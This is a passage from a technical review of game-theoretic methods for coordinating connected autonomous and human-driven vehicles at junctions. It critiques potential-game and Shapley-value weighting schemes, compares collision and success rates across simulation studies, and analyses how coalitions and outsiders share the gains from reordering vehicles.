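The method's solver has a similar limitation, because it may find only the best plan near its starting point. It starts from an initial set of actions, approximates the system function nearby and moves in the direction that improves it. In *Real-Time Solution-Seeking for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving via Time-Distributed Iterations*, Liu and Liu (2026) simulated five vehicles at a junction and compared two or three quick local steps at each update with a slower global search. The quick methods were accurate while the vehicles were far apart and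 made their largest errors when the vehicles were near the middle of the junction. Liu and Liu measured these errors as differences in planned acceleration, so the results don't show whether the quick methods ever chose a different passing order.

A simple remedy is to run the solver once from each plausible order and keep the best result. This takes only two runs for two vehicles, but with many vehicles there are again too many orders to check.

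### Unequal sensitivity to conflict

The proof by Liu and colleagues requires the pair term to have the same weight for every vehicle. Drivers may differ in α, because αᵢsᵢ still depends only on vehicle i's own action. Differences in β break the requirement, because the same gap then has a different value for each vehicle in the pair. *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic* therefore weights each pair term by the average of the two vehicles' β.

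This can produce a plan that is not an equilibrium. In the example, suppose vehicle 1's driver hardly minds conflict, with β₁ = 0.1, while vehicle 2 has β₂ = 1.9. The average is 1, so the system function has the same values as before and the software again plans for vehicle 2 to go first. But a crash lowers vehicle 1's utility by only 1 instead of 10. If vehicle 2 goes, vehicle 1 gets 2 − 1 = 1 by going and 0 by yielding, so it goes too, which raises its utility by 1 but lowers the system function by 8.

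Dividing each vehicle's utility by its own β solves the problem, as long as every β is positive. The pair terms are then equal again, and the function becomes:

P′ = Σᵢ (αᵢ/βᵢ)sᵢ + Σ gᵢⱼ

When vehicle i changes its action, its utility changes by a fixed factor βᵢ times the change in P′, which makes the game a weighted potential game. In the example, vehicle 1's self term for going becomes 2/0.1 = 20 and vehicle 2's becomes 3/1.9, or about 1.6. P′ is 20 if vehicle 1 goes first, 1.6 if vehicle 2 does and 11.6 if both go, so the software correctly plans for vehicle 1 to go first.

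The corrected function predicts self-interested behaviour, but it is a poor measure of what is good for the group. It gives vehicle 1 priority because that vehicle's driver cares so little about a crash. If the designers also want the plan to serve the group, they need a second function to measure the group's benefit, and the two functions may lead to different plans.

In practice, averaging may do little harm when all drivers strongly want to avoid a crash. Vehicle 1 would yield to a vehicle that is going as long as its β was above 0.2, and the original plan would then still be an equilibrium. The theory fails for drivers who seem not to care about conflict, and those are the drivers it is most important to predict.

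### Shapley values as weights

The designers also multiply each vehicle's self term by its Shapley value, and each pair term by the average of the two vehicles' Shapley values. This does not turn the exact potential game into a weighted one, as they say it does, even if all drivers are equally sensitive to conflict. In a weighted potential game, whenever a given vehicle switches its action, the change in the system function must be the same multiple of the change in that vehicle's utility. Suppose the Shapley weights are 1 for vehicle 1 and 3 for vehicle 2. If vehicle 1 switches from yielding to going while vehicle 2 goes, the system function falls by 18 and vehicle 1's utility by 8, a ratio of 2.25. If vehicle 1 makes the same switch while vehicle 2 yields, the system function rises by 4 and vehicle 1's utility by 3, a ratio of 1.33.

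The two ideas are linked, but the link treats Shapley values as payoffs. Ui (2000), in *A Shapley value representation of potential games*, proved that a game has a potential if and only if each player's payoff is its Shapley value in a cooperative game that depends on the players' actions. Each coalition's value must depend only on its own members' actions, since otherwise any game would meet this condition. When both vehicles go in the example, let vehicle 1 alone be worth 2, vehicle 2 alone 3, and the two together −15, their total utility. The Shapley values are then −8 and −7, which are the utilities in the table.

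Shapley values lose much of their meaning when they are used as weights. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, base their account of the Shapley value on efficiency, the condition that the shares add up to what the grand coalition is worth. *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic* lists linearity, symmetry and the null-player property but omits efficiency, because its weights do not divide anything. Symmetry then means only that two vehicles with the same influence on the system function receive the same weight. A vehicle may still get nothing for giving way, so the argument that the Shapley value is a fair share does not apply to these weights.

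The weights are easy to calculate for this system function. If the actions are fixed, each vehicle's Shapley value is its own self term plus half of each pair term it belongs to:

φᵢ = sᵢ + ½ Σⱼ gᵢⱼ

According to the paper, a vehicle's own utility is enough to work out the value. That is nearly right, but the utility includes each whole pair term instead of half. With this formula, the software would not need the paper's approximation, which groups similar vehicles to save computing time.

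The formula also leads to two problems when its values are used as weights. When vehicle 2 goes first in the example, the Shapley values are 0 for vehicle 1 and 3 for vehicle 2. If the next plan used these weights, vehicle 1's self term would have no effect, and no estimate of its driver's eagerness, however high, could reverse the order. When both vehicles go, the values are −3 and −2, and negative weights would turn the penalty for a crash into a reward. The rewards in the actual method are more finely graded than those in the example, so a weight of exactly zero is unlikely, but the software would still need a step to keep the weights positive, which the paper does not describe.

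The designers expect vehicles in the middle of a junction to have higher Shapley values because they are in more danger. But in the paper's formula, the pair term shrinks as two vehicles get closer to reaching the conflict point at the same time, which lowers their values. The weights may still work as a rule of thumb for deciding which vehicles need attention, and they appear to help in the designers' simulations.

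### Do drivers act in their own interest?

In the study of Washington drivers, Khakpour and colleagues partly tested the idea that human drivers are self-interested by comparing three versions of their model. In the first, each driver minimises their own cost while anticipating how others will respond. In the second, the drivers minimise their total cost together. In the third, each driver reacts to a fixed prediction of what the others will do. All three use the same cost terms, and the researchers fitted each version separately.

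When the models used only each vehicle's starting state and route, the self-interested version predicted positions best. Its average error was 7.45 metres, against 7.77 for the cooperative version and 7.78 for the one with fixed predictions. For vehicles with another vehicle nearby, the errors were 7.62, 8.04 and 8.09 metres respectively. In a separate test on 96 vehicles, the models also received each vehicle's final position, and their results did not differ significantly.

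Assuming self-interest gave better results, but only by about 4%. Most of the error was in timing, and some of that arose because the recordings did not include the traffic signals, which controlled three of the four junctions. Where signals determine who waits, selfish and cooperative drivers may do the same thing. The researchers use the equilibrium to compute what happens, and do not claim that drivers solve games in their heads.

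Another way to plan for self-interested drivers is to let the automated vehicle commit first. In a Stackelberg game, a leader chooses an action and a follower then makes its best response. In the two-vehicle example, if a CAV visibly commits to going, the human gets −8 for going and 0 for yielding, so the human should yield. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, describes automated vehicles that edge forward to claim the right of way in this way. It also warns that human drivers reason with only limited strategic depth. If the human has not noticed the CAV's commitment, or thinks it will back down, committing makes a crash more likely.

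Recorded traffic does not consistently show a leader and a follower. *Choose Your Game Wisely* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,879 interactions from six sets of recordings and noted when each vehicle began to depart from its expected speed. In one set, where the vehicles' paths crossed or converged from different directions, both vehicles began to depart from their expected speeds within 0.4 seconds of each other in 44% of cases. One clearly did so before the other in 49%, and only one did so at all in 7%. When one vehicle did change speed first, the other did not always respond. A planner that commits first therefore has to estimate both what the other driver wants and whether that driver will react to it.

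## How performance changes when some drivers do not cooperate

Shiyu Fang, Peng Hang and Jian Sun of Tongji University worked on two studies that tested cooperative driving methods among simulated human drivers. In the 2023 study, CAVs using a cooperative game had no collisions with conservative, normal or aggressive drivers. In the 2026 study, CAVs using a different cooperative game had collisions in about one in nine trials that included human drivers.

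### Drivers from a Shanghai junction

Fang and colleagues based their simulated drivers on recordings of a junction in Shanghai. They kept the 79 of 131 filmed interactions in which the second vehicle reached the conflict area less than three seconds after the first had left it. Traffic engineers call this gap the post-encroachment time and treat very short gaps as near misses.

A clustering program sorted the drivers into three types by speed and acceleration. The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that best explain observed behaviour, to estimate how much each type cared about efficiency, comfort and safety.

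| | Conservative | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of drivers | 46% | 41% | 13% |
| Average speed (m/s) | 1.34 | 3.31 | 6.29 |
| Top speed (m/s) | 1.60 | 4.42 | 6.98 |
| Weight on efficiency | 7.79 | 8.20 | 8.33 |
| Weight on comfort | 2.10 | 1.72 | 1.56 |
| Weight on safety | 8.44 | 5.70 | 3.69 |

Every tenth of a second, each simulated driver chooses one of six actions, such as accelerating, braking or turning. The choices form a Nash equilibrium. The reward formula is presumably misprinted, because as printed it gives a higher reward as a collision gets closer, which would make conservative drivers the most reckless.

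The CAVs combine a cooperative objective with level-k reasoning, a theory of how many steps people take in reasoning about one another's decisions. A level-0 driver plans as if the other vehicles were standing still. A level-1 driver assumes the others are at level 0, predicts their paths and plans around them. A level-2 driver assumes they are at level 1 and does the same.

Fang and colleagues use these levels to assign right of way, since a vehicle at a higher level plans its path around vehicles at lower levels. Their software plans paths for each possible assignment of levels to traffic streams, then chooses the assignment that scores best on how close the vehicles get to their destinations. The levels run only from 0 to 2 because people rarely reason beyond level 2. With more than three conflicting streams, some must share a level, and the levels don't determine which of those streams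 goes first.

The score treats turning vehicles differently from those going straight, based on who went first at the filmed junction. The researchers' formula for the probability p that the vehicle going straight passes first is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 0.0925 × d(turning) − 0.1332 × d(straight) + 2.35

Here d is each vehicle's distance in metres from its destination. If both are 30 metres away, the vehicle going straight passes first about 76% of the time.

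### Three tests of the 2023 method

The first test used only CAVs. At every traffic volume, the cooperative method produced higher average speeds than a batch strategy, which groups the vehicles in each stream and serves the groups in order of arrival. In an example with eight vehicles, it cut the total delay almost in half.

In the second test, CAVs made up 20%, 60% or 100% of the traffic, and all the human drivers were of the normal type. Speeds rose and delays fell as the share of CAVs increased. The cooperative method's lowest average speed was higher than the batch strategy's highest. When all the vehicles were CAVs, no post-encroachment time was shorter than 1.31 seconds. Human drivers made these times longer on average, but also made dangerously short ones more common.

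The third test compared different types of human driver, with CAVs making up 60% of traffic. When conservative drivers replaced half of the normal human drivers (a fifth of all traffic), the share of vehicles travelling below 2.4 metres per second rose from 22% to 67%. Aggressive drivers also increased the share of slow vehicles, even though they drove faster themselves. There were no collisions or deadlocks, and total delay differed little between the three mixes.

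Part of the rise to 67% follows from how the researchers defined conservative drivers. These drivers enter at 1.34 metres per second and aim for 1.60, so they would count as slow even on an empty road. If each vehicle appears once in the figures, the conservative drivers account for at most 20 of the 45 extra percentage points, and the other 25 or more must come from vehicles they held up.

Fang and colleagues then recreated the mix of drivers at the filmed junction and replaced all the normal drivers with CAVs. Total delay fell by 42.5%, and the average speed rose by 0.3 metres per second. The CAVs had the same entry speeds, target speeds and reward weights as the drivers they replaced, so the improvement probably came from how the CAVs planned. In one example, the CAVs moved as if to go first, and an aggressive driver slowed down.

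The size of the improvement is uncertain because the study reports no repeat runs or margins of error, and each simulation lasted two minutes. At 300 vehicles an hour per lane, about ten vehicles would use each lane in that time.

### Eight vehicles and seven methods

*Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic* reports a larger comparison of the adaptive potential game with six other methods. In each trial, eight vehicles approached a junction without signals, starting 30 to 50 metres from the stop line at 6 to 10 metres per second. Three to eight were CAVs, and the rest had simulated drivers of the same three types as in 2023. The researchers ran 100 trials at each penetration rate.

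The adaptive method was tested against a coalition game and five other methods: a car-following rule, a rule-based search for a passing order, a randomised tree search, a method that enforces safety constraints on timing, and a path-finding method. The table shows the percentage of trials with a collision. The averages in the last column cover only trials with human drivers.

| Method | 37.5% CAVs | 50% | 62.5% | 75% | 87.5% | 100% | Average with humans |
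|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive potential game | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Car-following rule | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Rule-based search | 5 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 6.2 |
| Tree search | 9 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Timing constraints | 21 | 15 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 10.4 |
| Coalition game | 9 | 11 | 18 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 11.4 |
| Path finding | 23 | 18 | 19 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 14.2 |

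The coalition game led to no collisions in 100 trials with eight CAVs. When one of the eight vehicles had a human driver who did not follow the game's plan, collisions occurred in 9 of 100 trials. A difference this large would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand.

In the researchers' figures, path finding had higher average and maximum collision rates than the coalition game, although they describe the coalition game as the worst method on both measures. The method with timing constraints had a maximum of 21%, which was also higher than the coalition game's. The coalition game had the highest collision rate when only one driver was human.

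They attribute the coalition game's collisions to its assumption that everyone will cooperate. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why path finding, which isn't a game, had more collisions. The car-following rule had far fewer, although it involves no negotiation. How each method responds when a vehicle does something unexpected may matter more than whether the method is a cooperative game.

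The coalition game's collision rate peaked at 18% with three human drivers, twice its rate with one or five. This peak may be due to chance. If the true rate were the same at all five penetration rates, differences at least this large would arise in about 23% of experiments. Collisions may instead depend on the number of pairs of a CAV and a human driver. Eight vehicles form 15 such pairs at 37.5% penetration, 16 at 50% and 7 at 87.5%. The results fit both explanations about equally well, so they don't show that any particular mix is the most dangerous.

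The adaptive method's advantage is much clearer. It had two collisions in 500 trials with human drivers, compared with 57 for the coalition game and 21 for the car-following rule. Its true collision rate at the higher penetration rates is probably not zero. Even if it were 1%, there would be more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no collisions in 100 trials.

However, the adaptive method had a slightly higher rate of near misses than the car-following rule. Excluding collisions, 1.4% of interactions under the adaptive method had a post-encroachment time below one second, the researchers' threshold for high risk, compared with 1.3% under the car-following rule.

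### Success and delay

A method can avoid collisions by making everyone wait, so the researchers also measured how often all eight vehicles cleared the junction within 40 seconds without a collision. The adaptive method succeeded in 93% of trials at the two lowest penetration rates, 97% at the next two and 99% at the two highest. At 37.5% penetration, only one of the seven failures in 100 trials was a collision, so the other six trials must have run out of time.

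The coalition game also succeeded more often as the share of CAVs rose, though still less often than the adaptive method. The other five methods succeeded less often as CAVs replaced human drivers, even though none of them had collisions when every vehicle was a CAV. The researchers attribute the decline to these methods becoming slower.

Delay followed a similar pattern, falling with penetration under the coalition game and rising under the five methods that are not games. The researchers say that the adaptive method had the shortest delay at every penetration rate, with 7.6 seconds when all vehicles were CAVs. But they also say that path finding and timing constraints were slightly faster at low rates. These two methods had collisions in 15% to 23% of trials when half or more of the vehicles had human drivers, so their speed was no real advantage.

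Many earlier studies found that traffic improves as CAVs become more common. The researchers suspect this is partly because those studies simulated human drivers with the intelligent driver model, a standard formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed and its gap to the vehicle ahead. They argue that this effectively made human drivers pass in order of arrival, so CAVs met little resistance.

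### What adaptation adds

As vehicles approach, the adaptive method updates its Shapley weights and its estimates of what each human driver wants. The researchers switched off each update in turn, then both, to see how much each contributed.

| Updates in use | 37.5% CAVs | 50% | 62.5% | 75% | 87.5% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 79% | 87% | 88% | 90% | 92% | 96% | 88.7% |
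| Driver estimates only | 89% | 90% | 86% | 91% | 95% | 96% | 91.2% |
| Shapley values only | 90% | 91% | 90% | 93% | 94% | 97% | 92.5% |
| Both | 93% | 93% | 97% | 97% | 99% | 99% | 96.3% |

The updates helped most when five of the eight drivers were human, raising the success rate from 79% to 93%. In one trial without the updates, the system gave priority to a CAV that was already in the junction, but a human driver kept accelerating and the two collided. With the same starting positions and the updates on, the CAVs slowed down for the driver and there was no collision.

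Differences of two or three points in this table may be due to chance, so they are weak evidence that one version is better. With CAVs alone, success fell from 99% to 97% when the researchers switched off the driver estimates but kept the Shapley values on, although this should have no effect when there are no human drivers to estimate. At 62.5% penetration, using only the driver estimates did slightly worse than using neither update.

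The method still succeeded in 79% to 96% of trials without either update, so much of its performance comes from the rest of its design, such as its utility function and collision constraints.

### Was the comparison fair?

The coalition game in the comparison comes from the 2021 study of motorway merging by Hang, Lv and others, who designed it for CAVs alone. The 2026 study tested it at a junction among human drivers, whom the software cannot control, but does not explain how the researchers adapted it.

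The original method doesn't assume that everyone will cooperate, because it lets vehicles leave the coalition, but a vehicle that leaves still follows a path the software has chosen. A version that treated human drivers as outsiders and predicted their movements might have had fewer collisions. The team also left out the 2023 method, which would have been a natural comparison because they had already tested it with human drivers at a junction.

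They also designed the adaptive method and chose its settings after preliminary experiments. They do not say whether they tuned the other methods as carefully. Still, the gap between the two games was so wide that tuning alone seems unlikely to explain all of it.

### Testing with real cars

The researchers also tested the adaptive method at a Tongji University test site. Each digital scene combined two or three real CAVs with several virtual human-driven vehicles, five to twelve vehicles in all. The real cars reacted to the virtual ones as if those were also on the road, and safety drivers could take over at any time.

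For comparison, they first ran two CAVs on a planner from an autonomous driving start-up, alongside one human-driven car. All three accelerated for eight seconds, then braked abruptly when they got too close, and none of them moved. The human driver soon left, but the two CAVs stayed still until their safety drivers intervened, at about 24 and 35 seconds.

The researchers then switched to the adaptive method and added three virtual human-driven vehicles. The system initially planned for one CAV to go early, but a virtual driver kept accelerating, so the system slowed the CAV down. All the vehicles cleared the junction.

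The second run was harder because it had more vehicles, but this time a device in the human driver's car displayed the speeds that the adaptive method recommended. The driver was free to ignore them and initially considered accelerating, but followed the advice after noticing other vehicles approaching fast. One run of each kind is not enough to tell how much of the improvement came from the adaptive method and how much from communicating its recommendations to the driver.

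These runs show that the software can control real cars ten times a second. They provide little evidence about safety around uncooperative people, because the one driver in a real car was experienced and cooperated in the end.

### Why the two studies can differ

The absence of collisions in the 2023 study is consistent with the coalition game's collisions in the 2026 study because the two studies tested different cooperative methods. The 2023 method already accounted for how human drivers respond to other vehicles.

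Its path planner also searched only for collision-free paths. If it found none, it widened the search, and if that failed, the simulation stopped and reported no solution. A situation that might have ended in a crash could therefore have stopped the simulation instead.

Speed probably mattered too, because CAVs in the 2026 trials had less time to correct a wrong prediction. Vehicles in those trials started at 6 to 10 metres per second, whereas in the 2023 study conservative drivers entered at 1.34 metres per second and aggressive ones at 6.29. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the hardest braking available to the simulated drivers in 2023, a vehicle needs about 5 metres to stop from 6.29 metres per second and 12.5 metres from 10.

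Collisions also had many more chances to occur in the 2026 study. An event that happens in a few percent of encounters can easily not occur in a short simulation. Researchers could separate these explanations by running the 2023 method in the 2026 trials.

### Tracing a 14% loss

*Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic* also cites field experiments in which efficiency fell by up to 14% in mixed traffic. Its reference is a 2023 article by Mohit Garg and Mélanie Bouroche of Trinity College Dublin. The figure probably matches one in Garg's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Exploiting Connected Autonomous Vehicles to Improve Mixed Traffic Safety and Efficiency*, which lists the article among its publications. But the thesis describes a computer simulation, and mixed traffic did not cause the loss.

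Garg simulated a seven-kilometre stretch of Ireland's M50 motorway using real traffic counts. To make driving safer, Garg increased the time gap to the vehicle ahead from 0.6 to 1 second for CAVs and from 1.5 to 2 seconds for human drivers. With 70% CAVs and perfect communication, the longer gaps reduced safety conflicts by 75% but increased travel time by 14.08%.

In the same simulations, traffic with 70% CAVs was 44.7% more efficient than traffic with only human drivers, or 33.3% more efficient when 70% of the radio messages were lost. With lost messages, the longer gaps added only 2.6% to travel time. *Can listening to more neighbours help CAVs be faster and safer?* (2023), a related paper from the Dublin project, reports that slightly increasing the CAVs' time gaps could improve safety without reducing efficiency if engineers tuned the controls properly.

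The safety gains from CAVs in these simulations depend partly on how Garg defines a conflict. A human-driven vehicle is in conflict if it would hit the one ahead within 1.5 seconds at their current speeds, but the threshold for a CAV is 0.75 seconds because it reacts faster. The same situation can therefore count as a conflict for a human driver but not for a CAV. The study concerns vehicles that follow one another on a motorway, so its results are of little help in deciding who should go first at a junction.

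### Tests by other teams

Other teams' results don't consistently favour one kind of game. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent MCTS for Safety-Critical Coordination in Mixed-Autonomy Roundabouts* (2025) tested four CAVs and four human-driven vehicles at a two-lane roundabout. The paper's own tree search led to collisions in 2% of cases, compared with 29% for a Nash game and 33% for a Stackelberg game, in which one vehicle commits first. Neither game assumes that drivers cooperate, so dropping that assumption does not by itself make a method safe.

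In the 2026 Tongji comparison, a different tree search had collisions in 9% of trials with the same mix of vehicles. In both studies, the team's own method performed best.

*CoopDistill* (2026) covers merging, a roundabout and a junction, each with four different shares of CAVs in traffic. A potential game, an auction, first come, first served and a predictive controller all avoided collisions involving CAVs. Two machine-learning methods had some, at rates of 1% or less. Since even first come, first served avoided these collisions, the result may depend more on how a test models human drivers and emergency braking than on the choice of game.

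The potential game's main problem in these tests was blocked traffic. Although the method does not assume cooperation, it can still leave vehicles waiting for one another. It adjusted the vehicles' speeds but kept them on fixed paths. CoopDistill, which also let vehicles adjust their paths locally, reduced the average delay by 24.8% at the merge, 27.3% at the roundabout and 7.3% at the junction.

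Fan (2025), in *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 14 junctions, some controlled by traffic lights and others by automated vehicles that had learned when to stop or go. With 12 vehicle-controlled junctions, the share of vehicles involved in a collision fell from 1.58% when 20% of vehicles were automated to about 0.6% when 80% were. With four, it fell from 3.14% to 1.06%. With eight, collisions rose as the automated share increased from 20% to 40%, then fell.

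These rates are lower than those in the Tongji trials partly because Fan counts the vehicles that collide instead of the trials with a collision. If each collision involves two of eight vehicles, a collision in 9% of trials means that 2.25% of vehicles collide.

Adding more CAVs may also bring diminishing returns. In *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (2025), overall performance improved up to about 60% penetration and then levelled off. The number of vehicles getting through the junction barely changed at any penetration rate, probably because the road was already near capacity. The 60% threshold is approximate because there were only 20 runs at each rate.

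### Drivers who exist only in software

The human drivers in Fan's test all follow the intelligent driver model. A driver who follows a formula can be easy to predict and may never push in, so a method that works well there may do worse around real people.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust-MARL*, have a promising way of dealing with uncooperative drivers, but also test it on polite ones. Each CAV keeps a trust score between 0 and 1 for its neighbours and updates it after every interaction:

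new trust = (1 − a) × old trust + a × cooperation

Cooperation is 1 if the neighbour's behaviour helped the CAV and 0 otherwise, and *a* sets how quickly trust changes. When trust falls below a threshold, the CAV chooses its actions based only on its own reward. As an invented example, suppose trust starts at 0.8, *a* is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5. Three unhelpful actions in a row would reduce trust to about 0.41, and the CAV would stop cooperating.

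In these simulations, a human driver changes lanes only if the driver behind in the new lane would not have to brake too hard, and can also consider how much the lane change would delay others. Real drivers who force their way into a gap break the first rule, and they are the most important ones for a trust score to detect.

The Tongji drivers are more varied, but their behaviour is based on 79 interactions at one junction, divided among three types. A simulated driver also keeps the same preferences throughout a trial, which makes those preferences easier to estimate. Real drivers may become impatient, get distracted or change their minds.

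The simulated drivers' goals also suit the adaptive method, because the drivers weigh progress and comfort against safety using fixed weights, and the method estimates similar weights. It might do worse with drivers who do not behave this way. A fairer test would use a driver model from another team, or people in a driving simulator.

The reaction time a model assumes can greatly affect its safety results. When Garg raised the simulated drivers' reaction time from 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, the number of safety conflicts more than doubled with only human drivers and doubled when 70% of vehicles were CAVs. The Washington drivers that Khakpour and colleagues studied typically took over a second to perceive another vehicle, but the Shanghai model includes no such delay.

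People may also change how they drive as CAVs become more common. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) uses lane changes recorded in real traffic to estimate what human drivers and automated vehicles gain by cooperating, then simulates how their behaviour changes over repeated encounters. The simulated human drivers became more cooperative at every share of automated vehicles, most of all at 20%. Because the learning was simulated, it is not yet clear whether real drivers would become more cooperative or learn that a CAV will stop if they push in.

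## Who gains and who loses when some vehicles stay outside

When a vehicle declines to cooperate, the others lose every saving that needed its consent. In the three-vehicle example used earlier to explain side payments, cars A and B and bus C reach a conflict point in that order. Each car takes two seconds to cross and the bus takes four. Each second of waiting costs A 1 cent, B 2 cents and C 8 cents. If all three cooperate, they save 22 cents in total by crossing in the order C, B, A.

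The table shows the outcome, in cents, when one of the vehicles refuses to give up its place in the order of arrival and each pair that swaps splits its gain equally.

| Who refuses | Saving left | Refuser gives up | Others lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | B 1, C 6 |
| B | 0 | 5 | A 7, C 10 |
| C | 2 | 10 | A 6, B 4 |

B's refusal does the most damage, although B has the least to gain from cooperating. A and C cannot swap places around B without delaying it. Refusing costs B 5 cents and the other two vehicles 17 cents.

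If A refuses, B and C can still swap and share 8 cents. Both do at least as well as in the order of arrival, and neither would gain by leaving. But the bus gets 4 cents instead of the 10 it could have expected if A had joined.

Even that depends on how A behaves. If A's driver hesitates and takes five seconds to cross instead of two, B and C both clear the point three seconds later, which costs them 30 cents, far more than the 8 cents they save by swapping.

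### When a coalition's value depends on outsiders

A characteristic function gives each coalition a single value, which cannot reflect the different things outsiders might do. Sequencing games avoid this problem by requiring that a coalition leave outsiders no worse off. Beeson and Olver (2021), in *A Short Proof of Convexity of Step-out Step-in Sequencing Games*, point out that "no worse off" can mean several things, each of which produces a different game.

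*Step out-step in sequencing games* (Musegaas, Borm and Quant) relaxes the original rule about neighbours by letting a member leave its place and rejoin the queue anywhere further back. Members still cannot move ahead of an outsider who was in front of them.

Under this looser rule, A and C no longer need B's consent. A drops to the back, so the order becomes B, C, A. A loses 6 cents and C, the bus, gains 16, so together they save 10. B also crosses two seconds earlier and gains 4 cents without joining or paying anything.

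B's bargaining power falls as a result. Under the original rule, the core includes a division that gives B all 22 cents, because A and C can save nothing without B. Now A and C can together insist on at least 10 cents, which leaves B with at most 12. Beeson and Olver prove that the looser game is still convex, so its Shapley value lies in the core. B's Shapley share drops from 9 cents to about 5.7.

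### Guessing what the others will do

The looser rule still assumes that outsiders drive as planned. A more cautious approach gives each coalition the lowest value that outsiders could force on it. At a junction, an outsider could stop on the conflict point, which would make every coalition's value so low that almost any division would count as stable.

In *Optimistic and pessimistic approaches for cooperative games*, Atay and Trudeau (2024) reject this approach because it relies on threats that outsiders have no reason to carry out. In one of their examples, three users share a production facility, and every coalition smaller than the full group has a worst-case value of zero. If outsiders instead do what is best for themselves, the values those coalitions can guarantee themselves range from 1 to 24.

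Atay and Trudeau therefore set a lower limit by letting the outsiders choose first, in their own interest, and an upper limit by letting the coalition choose first. For B alone, the time until it clears the point costs 4 cents if it goes first and 16 cents if it goes last. These limits are reasonable for outsiders who act deliberately, but they do not cover a driver who stalls in the middle of the junction by mistake.

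Atay and Trudeau prove that some division always respects both limits in problems like queues, where other people's choices can only reduce a coalition's options. Their proof uses the division in which everyone follows the best plan and nobody pays anything. In the example, B would wait four seconds and A six, without compensation. They would accept this only if they expected to do no better outside the coalition.

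Another approach comes from research on cross-border pollution, where a country leaving a treaty has to guess how the others will respond. Tulkens and Chander (1997) adapted the core to this problem in *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities*. In *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, Chander and Tulkens (2006) explain their assumption that when a group leaves, the remaining parties stop cooperating and each acts in its own interest.

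In the looser queue, this means that A and C return to the order of arrival if B leaves, so B gains nothing. But A and C would give up 10 cents by doing so. If they kept cooperating, B would gain 4 cents by staying outside.

*N‐person games in partition function form* (Thrall and Lucas, 1963) developed a theory that can include both possibilities. A partition divides all the players into groups. *A Farsighted Stable Set for Partition Function Games* (Chander, 2015) defines a partition function as one that gives a coalition a separate value for each partition it belongs to. B on its own is worth 0 if A and C act separately and 4 if they act together. In a related model without side payments, *Discrete Partition Function Games* (Lucas and Maceli, 1977) uses the lower figure as the amount a player can secure alone.

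The extra detail makes the calculation much larger. For ten vehicles, a partition function has 562,595 coalition values, compared with 1,023 for a characteristic function.

### How the assumption changes the core

The assumption determines which payments count as stable. The table gives the possible ranges in cents when the vehicles cross in the order C, B, A. B's gain is relative to crossing in order of arrival.

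| Assumption about vehicles that leave the coalition | Bus pays | B's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may swap places around an outsider | 12 to 32 | 0 to 22 |
| Members may drop back, and the other two separate if one vehicle leaves | 12 to 32 | 0 to 12 |
| Members may drop back, and the other two stay together if one vehicle leaves | 14 to 32 | 4 to 12 |
| Vehicles that leave cross last | 0 to 32 | −8 to 12 |
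| Vehicles that leave cross first | 0 to 12 | −6 to 4 |

Unlike the other ranges, the last one sets a maximum for each group. It contains the divisions in which no group does better than it would by crossing first, whereas the core guarantees every group a minimum.

Whether a payment is stable therefore depends on what the other vehicles would do if one left. If the bus pays 12 cents, B can gain at most 2 cents by cooperating. That is enough to keep B in the group if A and C would separate after B left. If A and C would stay together, it is not enough, because B could gain 4 cents by staying outside.

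Chander also considers players who look several moves ahead. B might leave to gain 4 cents, but A and C might then separate so that B loses its advantage and wants to return. B would anticipate this and stay. Under Chander's conditions, every division that is stable when A and C separate is also stable for these farsighted players.

Chander supports this reasoning with a game that players can repeat without limit. Countries can renegotiate a treaty over many years, but vehicles at a junction have only seconds and may never meet again. For a single encounter, it seems more realistic to assume that A and C will keep the 10 cents they can save together.

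### Costs to vehicles outside

The four axioms behind the Shapley value apply only to members of the coalition. Suppose A and C ignored B's place and swapped. Together they would save 26 cents, and B would lose 4 cents. Giving A and C 13 cents each would satisfy all four axioms, even though B would lose money and have no say in the swap.

The vehicles would cross in the same order as when all three cooperate, and the total saving would still be 22 cents, but it would be distributed differently. Someone who checked only the total cost, or only whether the members had shared their gain fairly, would miss B's loss.

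*Equilibria in routing games with connected autonomous vehicles may not be strong* gives a more detailed example of losses to outsiders, though it concerns the choice between two routes rather than which vehicle goes first at a junction. In the main simulation, ten CAVs and five human-driven vehicles all start on the shorter route, and none would save time by switching alone.

Three CAVs then switch to the longer route together. An adaptive traffic light responds to the extra traffic by increasing that route's green time from 19 to 31 seconds in each 50-second cycle and cutting the shorter route's from 21 to 9. Two of the three CAVs now arrive in 52 seconds instead of 58 and 59, and the third in 57 instead of 59.

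The three members save 15 seconds in total, while the other seven CAVs lose 98. One of the seven, CAV 0, takes 77 seconds instead of 27. The average for all ten CAVs rises from 48.3 to 56.6 seconds, or 17%. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's report that average travel times rose by about 30%, with only a slightly larger increase for human drivers than for CAVs.

The paper proves that no such club can form in its model if the signal timing is fixed, because vehicles that switch together would then only slow one another down. With adaptive signals, clubs could form under 244 of the tested combinations of signal settings and traffic. The simulation uses a very simple network and gives the vehicle that organises the club every vehicle's travel time for every possible combination of routes.

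A junction controller might cause a similar problem if it gave priority to the approach with the most connected vehicles. A group could then gain by arriving together, at the expense of drivers on other approaches. The study did not test this, but its result is a reason to check how a controller treats vehicles outside a coalition.

### Why refusing can pay

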